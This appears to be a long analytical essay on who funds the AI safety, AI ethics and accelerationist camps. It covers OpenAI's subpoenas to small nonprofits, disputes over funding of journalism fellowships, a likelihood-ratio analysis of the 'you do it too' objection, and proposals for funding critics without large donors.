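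A few weeks earlier, Sacks had made a different accusation, against the company Anthropic. He said it was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" by stirring up fear to win laws that would burden smaller competitors with paperwork. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse SB 53, the California law on catastrophic risks. Zeff doubts that a sophisticated strategy would include making an enemy of the federal government. Sacks's accusation is about a company's profits, so evidence about Moskovitz's grants neither supports nor refutes it.

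By August 2026, some critics had turned to a new set of donors. Pirate Wires (2026) warned that if OpenAI and Anthropic went public at high enough share prices, well over $100 billion pledged to philanthropy would become available. It described effective altruism as a movement that asks Americans to care less about America. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, answered a similar complaint in a Semafor interview quoted by The Next Web. He said the United States matters and Coefficient does fund work there, but other donors already serve it comparatively well. If the new money comes from large numbers of AI company employees, the phrase "small donor network" will be less accurate. The complaint about self-interest might apply more, because these donors would have more to give when their employers' shares rose.

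### OpenAI's subpoenas

Suspicion of secret backers led to legal demands on some small nonprofits. Musk had sued OpenAI to stop it from becoming a for-profit business, and Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. In August 2025, OpenAI began using the lawsuit to send subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) to nonprofits that had criticized its plans.

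One of them was the Midas Project, an AI watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that a man brought legal papers to Johnston's home while he was traveling. OpenAI wanted to know who had ever funded the group, when and how much, and asked for all its documents on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said the company could have looked up his tax filing, which showed less than $75,000 in income for the previous year. He said that if Musk was funding the group, he couldn't have been giving much.

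A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI at dinnertime. OpenAI asked him about Musk and also requested documents about SB 53, which was still a bill that Encode was helping to pass. At least seven nonprofits eventually said they had received subpoenas.

Calvin kept fairly quiet until the governor signed the bill, then published his account on October 10. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports the reply of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He said opposition to the restructuring from several organizations had also raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was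 any coordination". He considered the subpoenas a routine part of the lawsuit.

Encode answered that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded since. Johnston wrote that he had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and pointed out that he had criticized Musk's AI company even more harshly than OpenAI, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. FLI also received a subpoena, and OpenAI had a better reason to ask it about Musk, because he had been a donor. But OpenAI could have asked any of these groups about Musk without demanding their communications about a state bill.

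Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by saying so. In August, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then blocked further inquiry into the offer, and into any part Meta had played in it, for the time being.

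Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, but every insurer he approached refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one said the dispute was the reason. OpenAI completed its restructuring later that October. Musk's own lawsuit continued, and in January 2026 a federal judge ordered a jury trial for late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). None of this established that Musk was paying Encode or the Midas Project. Kwon had a point about disclosure. American charities can generally keep their donors' names from the public, so outsiders cannot check either his suspicion or the groups' denials.

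### The Tarbell fellows

NBC News reported on the subpoenas in October. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that the reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that FLI, one of the groups in the story, helps fund Tarbell. The center places early-career journalists in newsrooms and pays their salaries. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

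Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that a "strict firewall" separates funders from what fellows write, and that Tarbell never assigns stories or suggests angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving, another funder, said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. People at three of the host companies told Tani that the fellows work under their editors, not Tarbell. OpenAI declined to comment.

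NBC was right to add the disclosure, because a reader would want to know that a group in the story had helped pay for it. But the funding doesn't make the story false. Kwon had confirmed that OpenAI sent the subpoenas and posted an excerpt from one.

The broader worry is that Tarbell's donors are biasing the news. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. But many of its examples concern chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, and data centers' electricity use. AI ethics groups worry about most of these at least as much as Moskovitz does. The review also did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, and it acknowledges that readers pay more attention to negative headlines,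 which would encourage gloomy stories even without Tarbell.

A better point in the same article is about jobs. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, and Tarbell's program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. A donor can respect every editor's independence and still determine that a newsroom short of money has a reporter on AI instead of one on housing, which the firewall doesn't prevent. Tani thinks fellows have produced good work, including stories critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice about reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, briefly had a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

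The attacks have since become more partisan. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traces Tarbell's funding to Moskovitz and calls him "a left-wing tech billionaire".

### Targets outside AI safety

Groups outside AI safety have also come under suspicion of having hidden backers. OpenAI sent one of its subpoenas to the San Francisco Foundation, which had been asking California's attorney general to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, a request that has little to do with human extinction.

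Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, left fairness and privacy work out of her tally, so the people who make the funding charge don't agree on how far it extends beyond AI safety.

### The accusers' own backers

Sacks made his accusation as a venture capitalist, and Kwon made his on behalf of a company worth about half a trillion dollars. Technology investors on their side were also funding super PACs. These financial interests weaken their claims to the extent that a listener has to take those claims on trust.

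Weiss-Blatt's tally requires little trust, because anyone can look up the grants and add them. It would be just as accurate if Sacks had paid her to compile it. Kwon's remarks about Encode require much more trust. He offered a suspicion without records, and OpenAI, which wanted its restructuring to go through, had an obvious reason to make critics look like Musk's agents. Sacks's claim about public opinion is somewhere in between, since the donations are on record but their effect on the public is his guess.

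The accusers' backers matter more if the accusers want people to ignore anyone who depends on a technology fortune, because people would then have to ignore Sacks and Kwon too. This affects the accusers' standing to demand such a rule, but it does not make Moskovitz's spending any smaller or his grantees any less dependent on him.

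## The symmetry objection and what it can prove

Defenders of AI safety's donors often answer the funding charge by pointing to other groups' donors. The clearest case on record is in Politico's investigation of the Senate fellows, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). Remco Zwetsloot, the Horizon Institute's executive director, and Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, both pointed out that other groups also pay for technology fellows in Congress, and named TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Politico does not report either man drawing a conclusion from this.

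Ozy Brennan supplied part of the argument in a reply to Torres, saying that all social movements raise money and coach their spokespeople. Zvi Mowshowitz supplied another part after the hosts of the All-In Podcast, who include Sacks, accused effective altruists of astroturfing, which means paying for a campaign and passing it off as a spontaneous public movement. In *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast* (2025), Mowshowitz called the accusation false and "rather rich coming from venture capitalists". By his account, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta did astroturf, and they spent far more on lobbying than all the people worried about AI combined.

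Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. If the people who argue for a position depend on billionaires' money, that discredits the position.
2. AI safety groups, AI ethics groups and accelerationists all depend on billionaires' money.
3. So the money discredits all three positions or, if premise 1 is false, none of them.
4. So nobody can cite the money as a reason to prefer one of the three.

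There is a lot of truth in premise 2. Gebru's own institute, DAIR, started with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society, according to its *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster*. A joint MIT and Harvard project on AI ethics received $26 million between 2017 and 2022, and Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* lists Omidyar's Luminate and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the donors. But "billionaires' money" is a somewhat loose description of Ford's money, since no living billionaire runs the foundation.

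The debate also includes views outside these three positions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) mentions open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and people outside the rich countries, among others, and says that many people hold combinations of views that fit no camp. Some of those views presumably have no rich backer, so Premise 2 doesn't apply to them, and the critics' own rule would favor them over all three camps.

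People use the argument to show that a critic is inconsistent, that the criticism is false, or that the criticism is true but useless for choosing a side. Each conclusion needs different support, and the argument cannot establish all three.

### Is the critic inconsistent?

Philosophers call the reply "you do it too" a *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and textbooks class it as a fallacy. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, thinks this is too hasty. In one example, a father who smokes tells his son not to. The son would be wrong to conclude that smoking is safe, but he has some reason to doubt that his father means what he says, and an insincere person is a poor authority. So hypocrisy can affect how far to trust a speaker, even though it has no bearing on whether smoking is harmful.

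Aikin also thinks an insincere speaker's arguments deserve more suspicion, because the speaker may have picked the convenient evidence and left out the standard objections, and a listener new to the subject would not notice. Someone who writes about Moskovitz every week but never about the donors on his own side has probably left something out.

The charge holds only under certain conditions. The two cases have to be alike. A child who has to go to bed at 7:30 may complain that his father stays up much later, but there is no double standard if adults need less sleep. The behavior also has to be a habit, because a vegetarian who gives in and eats ribs once is weak-willed rather than insincere. Finally, it has to be recent, because a man who was an altar boy thirty years ago can be a sincere atheist now.

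Gebru's published complaint is about billionaires who share a particular vision of artificial general intelligence and pay to bring it about. DAIR's own funding would make her inconsistent if she held that money from any large foundation discredits whoever takes it, but her complaint is narrower than that. She can answer that Ford's trustees are a different case. Whether they are depends on what they want and how much control they have over their grantees, and accusing her of hypocrisy doesn't settle either question.

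Sacks is in a weaker position to criticize AI safety's donors, because a rule against people with technology fortunes would cover him too. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks' Business Conflicts* (2025) recounts a New York Times report that he had more than 430 investments in crypto and AI companies while he advised the president on both subjects. Sacks called the reporting a "hoax".

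Several critics in Politico's article apply their standard to others too. Venkatasubramanian said that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had built his own network in Washington. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only looked independent. Such comparisons are a good check on a complaint about funding because they replace the donor with one that other people distrust.

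Zwetsloot and Levine's comparison does not show that these critics are inconsistent. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight had stated a general rule that congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organization paying them has policy interests at stake. The rule covers AAAS as much as Horizon, and Stretton could agree that it does. To show that he applied it selectively, someone would have to find a fellow who broke the rule and whom he had excused. The TechCongress example is a fair answer to a different complaint, that Horizon was doing something unprecedented.

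Even a successful charge of inconsistency binds only the person who holds the inconsistent views. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* discusses a mistake that the logicians Parry and Hacker named "illicit metabasis", in which a debater argues from premises that her opponent accepts, then claims to have proved the conclusion to everyone. If Sacks believes that billionaire money discredits a position, he has to give up either that belief or some of his own positions. A bystander who never believed it doesn't face that choice. In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, Lumer (2011) summarizes the traditional view that a tu quoque is a legitimate request for the other person to make his views coherent, but not a good argument for anything further.

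The charge can also support the argument of the person accused, which Aikin calls "tu quoque judo". His example is Al Gore, who warns about carbon emissions and travels by airplane. Gore is rich, well informed and eager to avoid looking like a hypocrite. If even he can't do without airplanes, that supports his point about how much has to change. Aikin compares him to a train passenger who urges everyone to rush an armed robber, and who is not a hypocrite if he declines to do it alone.

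Critics of donor power can use the symmetry objection as evidence for their own view. Even DAIR, which exists to be independent of big technology companies, needed four large funders. This suggests that independent research on AI is very hard to do without rich patrons, which supports the complaint that private money has too much power over public questions. O'Farrell (2026), the first general partner that Andreessen Horowitz hired, criticizes both sides in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. He opposes the super PAC that his old firm helped to found and the rival pro-regulation group that Anthropic executives support, yet he disclosed that he might put his own money into exposing the AI lobby. This argument doesn't help someone who objects only to Moskovitz, because it supports a complaint about the whole system.

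### Is the criticism false?

The symmetry objection cannot show this, because premise 2 already includes the critics' main factual claim. Anyone who argues that all three camps depend on billionaires' money accepts that AI safety groups do.

Both sides of a debate can be discredited even though somebody has to be right, so a defender can't refute premise 1 by pointing out that it discredits everybody. "Discredited" means that a person's word is no longer a good reason to believe something. If two witnesses disagree about whether a traffic light was red, one of them must be right, but if both were drunk, neither's word is a good reason to believe either answer.

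A better reason to reject premise 1, and one that doesn't depend on the other camps, is that judging a claim false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In a reply to Sacks that Roytburg reports, Matthew Adelstein said that even AI developers see some chance of human extinction, and that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it." The same reasoning applies to Omidyar and racial bias. Bristow and colleagues extend it to whole research communities, which may have objectionable origins and still develop valuable ideas. They suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from the specific version that Gebru and Torres attack.

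They also warn that academics who talk about existential risk can unintentionally help AI companies. This warning is compatible with everything Adelstein said.

But origins are not always irrelevant. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may well be at 20 degrees, and the reading is still no reason to think so. Philosophers call an argument of this form a debunking argument. It has two steps:

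1. Something explains why people hold a belief.
2. That thing would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

If both steps are right, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it. Sacks's claim about "propaganda money" is a debunking argument about American public opinion, and it would be a decent one if the donations had caused the distrust.

The first step often fails when critics apply it to researchers. Yudkowsky's institute turned to the dangers of AI about a decade before Open Philanthropy did, so Moskovitz's grants cannot be why Yudkowsky believes AI is dangerous. But the grants may well be why a senator has heard of those dangers, which makes the senator's impression that many experts are worried easier to debunk than the experts' worry itself.

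Selective debunking means explaining away beliefs one dislikes while sparing others that the same explanation fits equally well. If Americans distrust AI because Moskovitz paid for publicity, then other Americans may like it because technology companies paid for publicity. This is the strongest point in the symmetry objection. Fairness requires the critic to discount both opinions. People tend to use the objection to argue that the first opinion should not be discounted at all, but fairness does not require that.

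Accusations of hypocrisy also take up time. Aikin warns that someone losing an argument about the issue can switch to the opponent's character and win that argument instead. Scientific American advised readers to suppress their instinctive reaction to charges of duplicity so they could concentrate on the real question.

### Does the money help anyone choose?

This leaves the claim that the criticism is true of everyone and so favors no one. Some simple arithmetic shows when that is right.

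Suppose a reader starts with 1 to 1 odds that a proposed AI law would prevent serious harm. One expert says it would, and another says it wouldn't. The reader can't check their reasoning and has to rely on their word.

How much an expert's statement should change a reader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the expert would make the statement if the claim were true divided by the chance that she would make it if the claim were false. Suppose an advocate would endorse a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. The endorsement has a ratio of 4, so a reader who starts at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance that the claim is true. If an equally reliable opponent denies the claim, his denial has a ratio of 1/4, which returns the reader to even odds.

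Now the reader learns that a donor who wants the law pays the advocate. Someone in her position might endorse a true claim 90 percent of the time and a false one 60 percent, so her ratio drops to 1.5. The opponent's is still 1/4, so the odds become 3 to 8, a probability of about 27 percent. So if only one side has a donor, a funding charge can fairly do a lot of damage to that side's case.

Then the reader learns that the opponent also has a donor, who wants the law to fail. How this changes the reader's view depends on how strongly the money affects the opponent.

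| What the reader knows | Advocate's ratio | Opponent's ratio | Combined odds | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither expert has a donor | 4 | 1/4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Only the advocate has one | 1.5 | 1/4 | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| Both do, with equal effect | 1.5 | 1/1.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Both do, with less effect on the opponent | 1.5 | 1/2 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Both do, and the opponent would say no whatever the facts | 1.5 | 1 | 3 to 2 | 60% |

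The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If the experts start out equally reliable, the two discounts cancel only when they are the same size. The word "discredits" in the symmetry objection obscures this condition because it suggests that a position is either discredited or not. If trust comes in degrees, all three camps can deserve some discount while one deserves a much bigger one, so line 4 of the argument does not follow from line 3.

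The same arithmetic shows why "they took the money, so they're wrong" fails. If a donor's money makes an expert's testimony worthless, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the reader should be as confident in the claim as he was before. Her testimony would count against the claim only if donors paid more readily for false claims than for true ones. That could be true, since a company with the evidence on its side may not need to hire anybody, but anyone making the argument would have to show it.

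### What could break the symmetry

Whether both sides' claims should be discounted equally depends partly on their donors' financial stakes. A donor who will lose money if a law passes has a reason to keep funding its opponents whatever the evidence shows. Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees had financial motives. If he is right, its grantees' claims deserve a smaller discount than those of a company's lobbyists. That discount may still be large, because a donor sincerely convinced that AI will kill everyone may be as reluctant as an investor to fund people who disagree.

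Concentration matters because likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the speakers' mistakes are independent. Ten advocates with ten unrelated donors and a ratio of 1.5 each would move the reader from even odds to about 58 to 1. If a single donor picked all ten because they already agreed with him, all ten would say yes whether or not they were right, and the odds should barely go above 1.5 to 1. Raji raised a similar concern when she complained that the effective altruists in Washington were "so homogenous in their ideology". Several foundations can have the same problem if their staff all look for the same kind of applicant, so the number of donors is only a rough guide to independence.

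Disclosure can penalize honesty. Suppose both experts have donors who influence them equally, but only the advocate discloses this. The reader will put the chance at 27 percent when it should be 50. Weiss-Blatt could compile her tally because funders and recipients had published so many of the grants. Nobody could do the same for a group that keeps its donors secret, so the group's opponents would look more compromised simply because they had published more.

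The type of spending matters too, because a likelihood ratio of this kind applies only to what the reader takes on trust. A dataset that anyone can check needs no discount, but an attack advertisement usually offers nothing to check. A fellowship in a senator's office gives the public no testimony to discount, so the complaint about it has to be about power. Pointing out that the other camps also have rich patrons doesn't answer that complaint, because three sets of donors with influence over Congress are harder to defend than one.

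Differences in measured influence are the hardest to establish. To get figures like the 90 and 60 percent in the example, a researcher would have to find out what grantees say that they would not have said without the grant. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) tried to document such influence on AI ethics researchers. It looked at tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and concluded that 58 percent of those working on AI ethics were looking to big technology companies for money. It argues that professors who need grants will adjust their work to suit the companies even if nobody means to manipulate them, because applicants and funders may have different ideas of what ethics is.

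That mechanism is plausible, and it could operate at Ford or Coefficient Giving as easily as at Google. But the 58 percent figure measures how many people sought money, which doesn't show what effect the money had. It also includes anyone who had published a single paper on the ethics or social effects of AI in a little over five years. The project notes that companies may fund these people because they work on AI, whatever they think about ethics. Comparing the same group before and after a grant, as Francis did with the NAACP's board minutes, would give better evidence.

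A researcher could try this on the Omidyar Network, which put $30 million into generative AI in 2023. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reports that the network commissioned focus groups to help decide what to fund, and that immediate harms such as racial bias and deepfakes came out ahead of existential risk. One grant went to the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American labor federation, to bring workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures. Unions presumably wanted to do that anyway, in which case the grant was no more movement capture than CSET's grants were.

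## Consistent answers: object to all big donors, or to none

People who accept that all three camps depend on rich donors can respond consistently in two ways. They can object to large donors whatever the cause, or accept all of them on the grounds that many rich people backing different causes is better than leaving research to companies and the state. Hardly anyone in the AI debate fully holds either view, but a few people have come close to the first by criticizing their own donors.

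### Critics who include their own donors

In December 2021, when she launched DAIR with foundation grants, Gebru wrote in *The Guardian* that the leaders of big technology companies also control big philanthropy. She wrote that antagonizing a possible funder would risk her colleagues' jobs as well as her own. She wanted governments to pay for independent AI research institutes.

Gebru had good reason to present her new institute as free of such pressures, so her admission is better evidence than an opponent's accusation. She also applied her complaint to herself, which partly rebuts the hypocrisy charge. But a fear of offending funders doesn't show that any funder has changed what DAIR publishes.

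On the safety side, the complaint came from Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, who both study human extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that their field rested on moral views few people share, and that ordinary citizens should have to approve its policy recommendations because they will bear the risk. Cremer also wanted to break up the big funding bodies and make each organization less dependent on effective altruists and technology billionaires. In a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) called the field's main approach undemocratic because it suits "the interests of elites who are also contributing to existential risk".

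After FTX collapsed, Cremer (2023) recalled in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, that some effective altruists had urged her and her co-author not to publish the paper, for fear that their institutions would lose donations. Neither author knew whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, responded to the paper by offering to help fund in-depth criticism. The offer was generous, but it would have left the critics dependent on the same small network.

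Cremer already depended on large donors' money, because the Future of Humanity Institute, which she listed among the organizations that effective altruist donors supported, was helping to pay for her doctorate. Vox disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had given its Future Perfect section a grant. A defender of large donors could fairly point out that none of this money stopped her essay from being published. But researchers who decided to stay quiet would be much harder to find, though Cremer says several wrote to her privately.

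The American left has a longer tradition of refusing such money. INCITE! Women of Color Against Violence, a feminist network founded in 2000, tells its story in *Beyond the Non-Profit Industrial Complex*. In February 2004, the Ford Foundation offered it $100,000, and INCITE! committed to a tour and a conference. In July, Ford withdrew the offer because the group had published a statement supporting the Palestinian liberation struggle. Members replaced the money through house parties, phone calls and T-shirt sales.

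The anthology that followed, INCITE!'s *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* (2007), goes further than Gebru or Cremer. Two of its contributors, Tiffany Lethabo King and Ewuare Osayande, object even to sympathetic rich people who give without going through a foundation, because the donors would still end up controlling the movement. Andrea Smith, who wrote the introduction, thinks a group's constituents should fund it. On this view, it hardly matters whether a donor is Moskovitz, Omidyar or Andreessen.

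Smith also shows that criticism from opposite sides can lead to a rule for everyone. In the 1960s, conservatives complained that tax breaks were subsidizing left-wing causes, while the writer Robert Allen accused the Ford Foundation of steering the Black Power movement toward Black capitalism. Representative Wright Patman of Texas complained mostly about tax avoidance and economic power. In 1969 Congress passed a law that applied to private foundations whatever their politics. It taxed their investment income, limited their business activities, and required them to pay out a minimum each year and disclose more. If every camp in the AI debate has a donor problem, legislators could likewise restrict all the donors, and "you do it too" would be a reason to do so.

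### Paying critics without large donors

People who object to all large donors still have to explain who would pay for criticism of AI companies. The Forge, a publication for community organizers, lists only a handful of income sources for nonprofits and finds that nearly all of them involve a compromise. It also claims that "No grantmaker will ever fund organizing that genuinely threatens its own power." This claim is very hard to test, because anyone can say that the work a foundation funds was never a genuine threat.

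Dues and small gifts work best for small organizations. The Midas Project could have matched its income for the year before OpenAI's subpoena with 750 gifts of $100. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us, on which Gebru has appeared, asks its audience for money on the grounds that venture capitalists "aren't funding critical analysis of the tech industry". A research institute costs much more. Twenty staff at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which would require 30,000 members paying $100 each. Some campaigning organizations have that many members, but an institute that tests face recognition systems or traces training data would probably struggle to attract as many.

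Dues also create pressures. Members can leave if the research disappoints them, and a group that raises money through alarming emails has a reason to keep sending them. INCITE!'s contributors tend to use "constituents" to mean the people the work is supposed to serve. For AI, those may be refugees at a border or low-paid data labelers, who can rarely afford to pay a group's staff.

Public funding would solve this, but the critics of donors disagree about it. Gebru wants more of it. INCITE! refused government money from the start because it thought groups working against domestic violence had lost their independence after taking it. Much of the federal money came through the Department of Justice, and Smith says this led the groups to concentrate on criminal justice. An institute studying police or military AI would be in an awkward position if its funder were a government that buys both.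 Public funders could keep politicians out of decisions on individual grants, as science agencies try to do, but politicians would still set the budget.

Reich's flat tax credit would let citizens direct public money to charities. In one version he describes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, anyone who first gives away 3 percent of their income would get $1,000 more to direct to charities. This might increase total giving, but it would be hard on poorer donors. Someone earning the median personal income that Reich uses, about $31,000, would have to give away $930 before receiving anything.

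A voucher wouldn't have that problem. Nick Wagner, commenting on a blog post by Scott Alexander discussed below, proposed taxing the wealthy and giving everyone vouchers that only charities could redeem. Another reader predicted that the money would go to the United Way, missionary groups and wounded veterans, with less for causes like malaria and climate change. He is probably right, but AI groups would need only a tiny share. Giving 250 million adults a $50 voucher each year would cost $12.5 billion a year. If one adult in a thousand gave the voucher to groups working on AI, those groups would receive $12.5 million. That could support several institutes like the one with 20 staff, although it is less than 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

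Some effective altruists favor donor lotteries, in which people pool their gifts and a random draw picks one of them to direct the whole pool. The charity Giving What We Can has called this one of the most effective ways for smaller donors to give. The critical post *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* objects that the idea assumes anyone can evaluate grants well. For someone worried about donor power, the odds are a bigger problem, because they depend on how much each person puts in. In a $100,000 pool, someone who puts in $1,000 has a 1 percent chance of directing all of it, and someone who puts in $50,000 has a 50 percent chance. On average, both direct what they gave, so a lottery doesn't take power from large donors, though it may save small ones the trouble of researching grants.

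One alternative is to let citizen panels make some funding decisions. In 2022 Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for democratically controlled grantmaking, rewards for whistleblowers and money from a wider range of donors. He told her that the leadership was divided, and by her account nobody adopted any of her proposals. She argues partly that a more diverse group would make better decisions. Cremer and Kemp cite models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. They also point out that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping policies, so ordinary people can take a large, distant danger seriously.

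Other effective altruists doubted that panels would choose grants well. A panel that has to agree may avoid odd ideas that would probably fail but matter enormously if they worked. A random group of citizens would probably have given AI safety very little in 2016. People in the camp would call that a terrible mistake, whereas Raji might see it as money saved for something more urgent. A panel that learned about AI from the funder's own staff might also choose much the same grants as they would. The donor also has to be willing to hand over the decision.

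Commenting later under the name CarlaZoeC, Cremer said she had never wanted to democratize every procedure. She wanted experiments, and she praised FTX's charitable arm for trying regranting, in which a donor gives other people budgets to hand out as they see fit. As far as she knew, though, nobody at FTX had collected data on how well it worked. Regranting lets more people choose grants, but the donor still chooses those people, and the money can disappear if the donor is ruined, as Bankman-Fried's did.

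None of these sources is likely to replace large donors soon. Small watchdogs could survive without large donors, and a country that wanted independent AI research could pay for it. Until then, rejecting all large donors would force groups that criticize AI companies to become much smaller, while the companies kept their lobbying budgets. King and Osayande might accept that result, but Gebru evidently did not, since she took the grants and criticized the system that made her need them.

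### The case for many donors

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many effective altruists read, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), he argues that a society where hundreds of people can fund their own projects will try more things than one where government decides what to fund. Without these funders, he writes, progress would depend on "a monoculture, vulnerable to any minor flaw in the hegemon's priorities".

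He is fairly consistent about whose money he defends. When President Bush restricted federal funding for stem cell research in 2001, the insurance billionaire Eli Broad gave the field $25 million, and Omidyar sponsored a California ballot initiative to fill the gap with state money. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for bail reform. Robert Mercer, a hedge fund billionaire better known for backing conservative politicians, paid for most of a trial of the drug MDMA as a treatment for trauma. (The US drug regulator declined to approve the treatment in 2024, but Alexander's argument only requires that someone could try it.)

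Alexander's blog post *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* quotes Anand Giridharadas as a typical critic, who argues that democratic institutions help people "on behalf of all, and in a context of equality". Alexander replies by looking at how governments actually spend money. Money taken from Moskovitz and Tuna's bail project, he says, would join the $100 billion a year that American governments already spent on locking people up. He also thinks critics give rich people bad incentives, because a billionaire who is abused for his donations and admired for his yacht will buy more yachts. Someone like Moskovitz might buy more shares in an AI company instead of making a safety grant.

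Alexander sorted about 25 prominent tweets on each of three well-known gifts to see how much abuse donors get. He rated 19 of the tweets about Mark Zuckerberg's donation to Newark schools as negative, but 15 of those about Bill Gates's malaria work as positive. The sample is tiny, but if it is representative, people already judge gifts one at a time instead of objecting to all big donors or to none.

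Alexander's main reply to worries about power is that billionaires give little compared with what the government spends. The federal budget was about $4 trillion when he wrote, and he estimated all billionaire philanthropy at $10 billion, one four-hundredth as much. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism* gives similar figures for 2024, with almost $7 trillion in federal spending and $16 billion from the top 50 donors.

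This is the weakest part of his case, because a donor can be tiny beside the federal budget and still be the biggest funder in a field. In his own example, he estimated that the government spent only about $370 million a year on programs mainly about climate change, then praised the Hewlett Foundation for pledging $600 million. (He compared a whole pledge with one year of spending, and called it a gift by "one guy", though William Hewlett had died in 2001 and trustees ran the foundation.) Similarly, Open Philanthropy dominated the Center for AI Safety's funding, regardless of the size of the Pentagon's budget.

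Alexander wanted his argument to rest less on pluralism than on results, such as the ten million lives he thought the Gates Foundation might have saved. The argument from results is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant to CSET prevented or the lives that a campaign against regulation saved by making a new medicine available sooner. Someone who accepts all AI donors therefore has to rely on pluralism much more than Alexander did.

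Reich defends foundations more cautiously, and Alexander admitted that he was no longer sure how far they disagreed. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* quotes Reich as writing, "Foundations are plutocratic. We should not pretend otherwise." He argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this unaccountable power can still be useful, because it lets a foundation pay for an experiment that may take decades or fail completely. If the experiment works, the foundation should offer the result to the public, which can then decide whether to keep it, a process Reich calls an audition. Andrew Carnegie, for example, helped build more than 1,500 libraries between 1911 and 1917, and towns later took over the cost.

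Open Philanthropy's early grants for AI safety fit the first half of this description well. Few politicians cared about the subject in 2016, and any benefits were far away. The Horizon fellowships are harder to reconcile with the second half, because officials' approval of a donor's ideas is less convincing when the donor pays some of their staff, whichever organization is paying. Reich's argument gives almost no support to the super PACs on either side of AI regulation, since they exist to win the next election.

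Reich also sets conditions that many foundations don't meet. He wants them to close after perhaps 100 years, have at least $10 million or $50 million in assets, and let outside experts review their strategies. He admits that most may not be taking the risks that would justify their privileges. He quotes Gara LaMarche, who spent over 15 years at two of the largest foundations, as saying that courageous risk-taking "is not what most people associate with foundations".

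### When the donors come from one class

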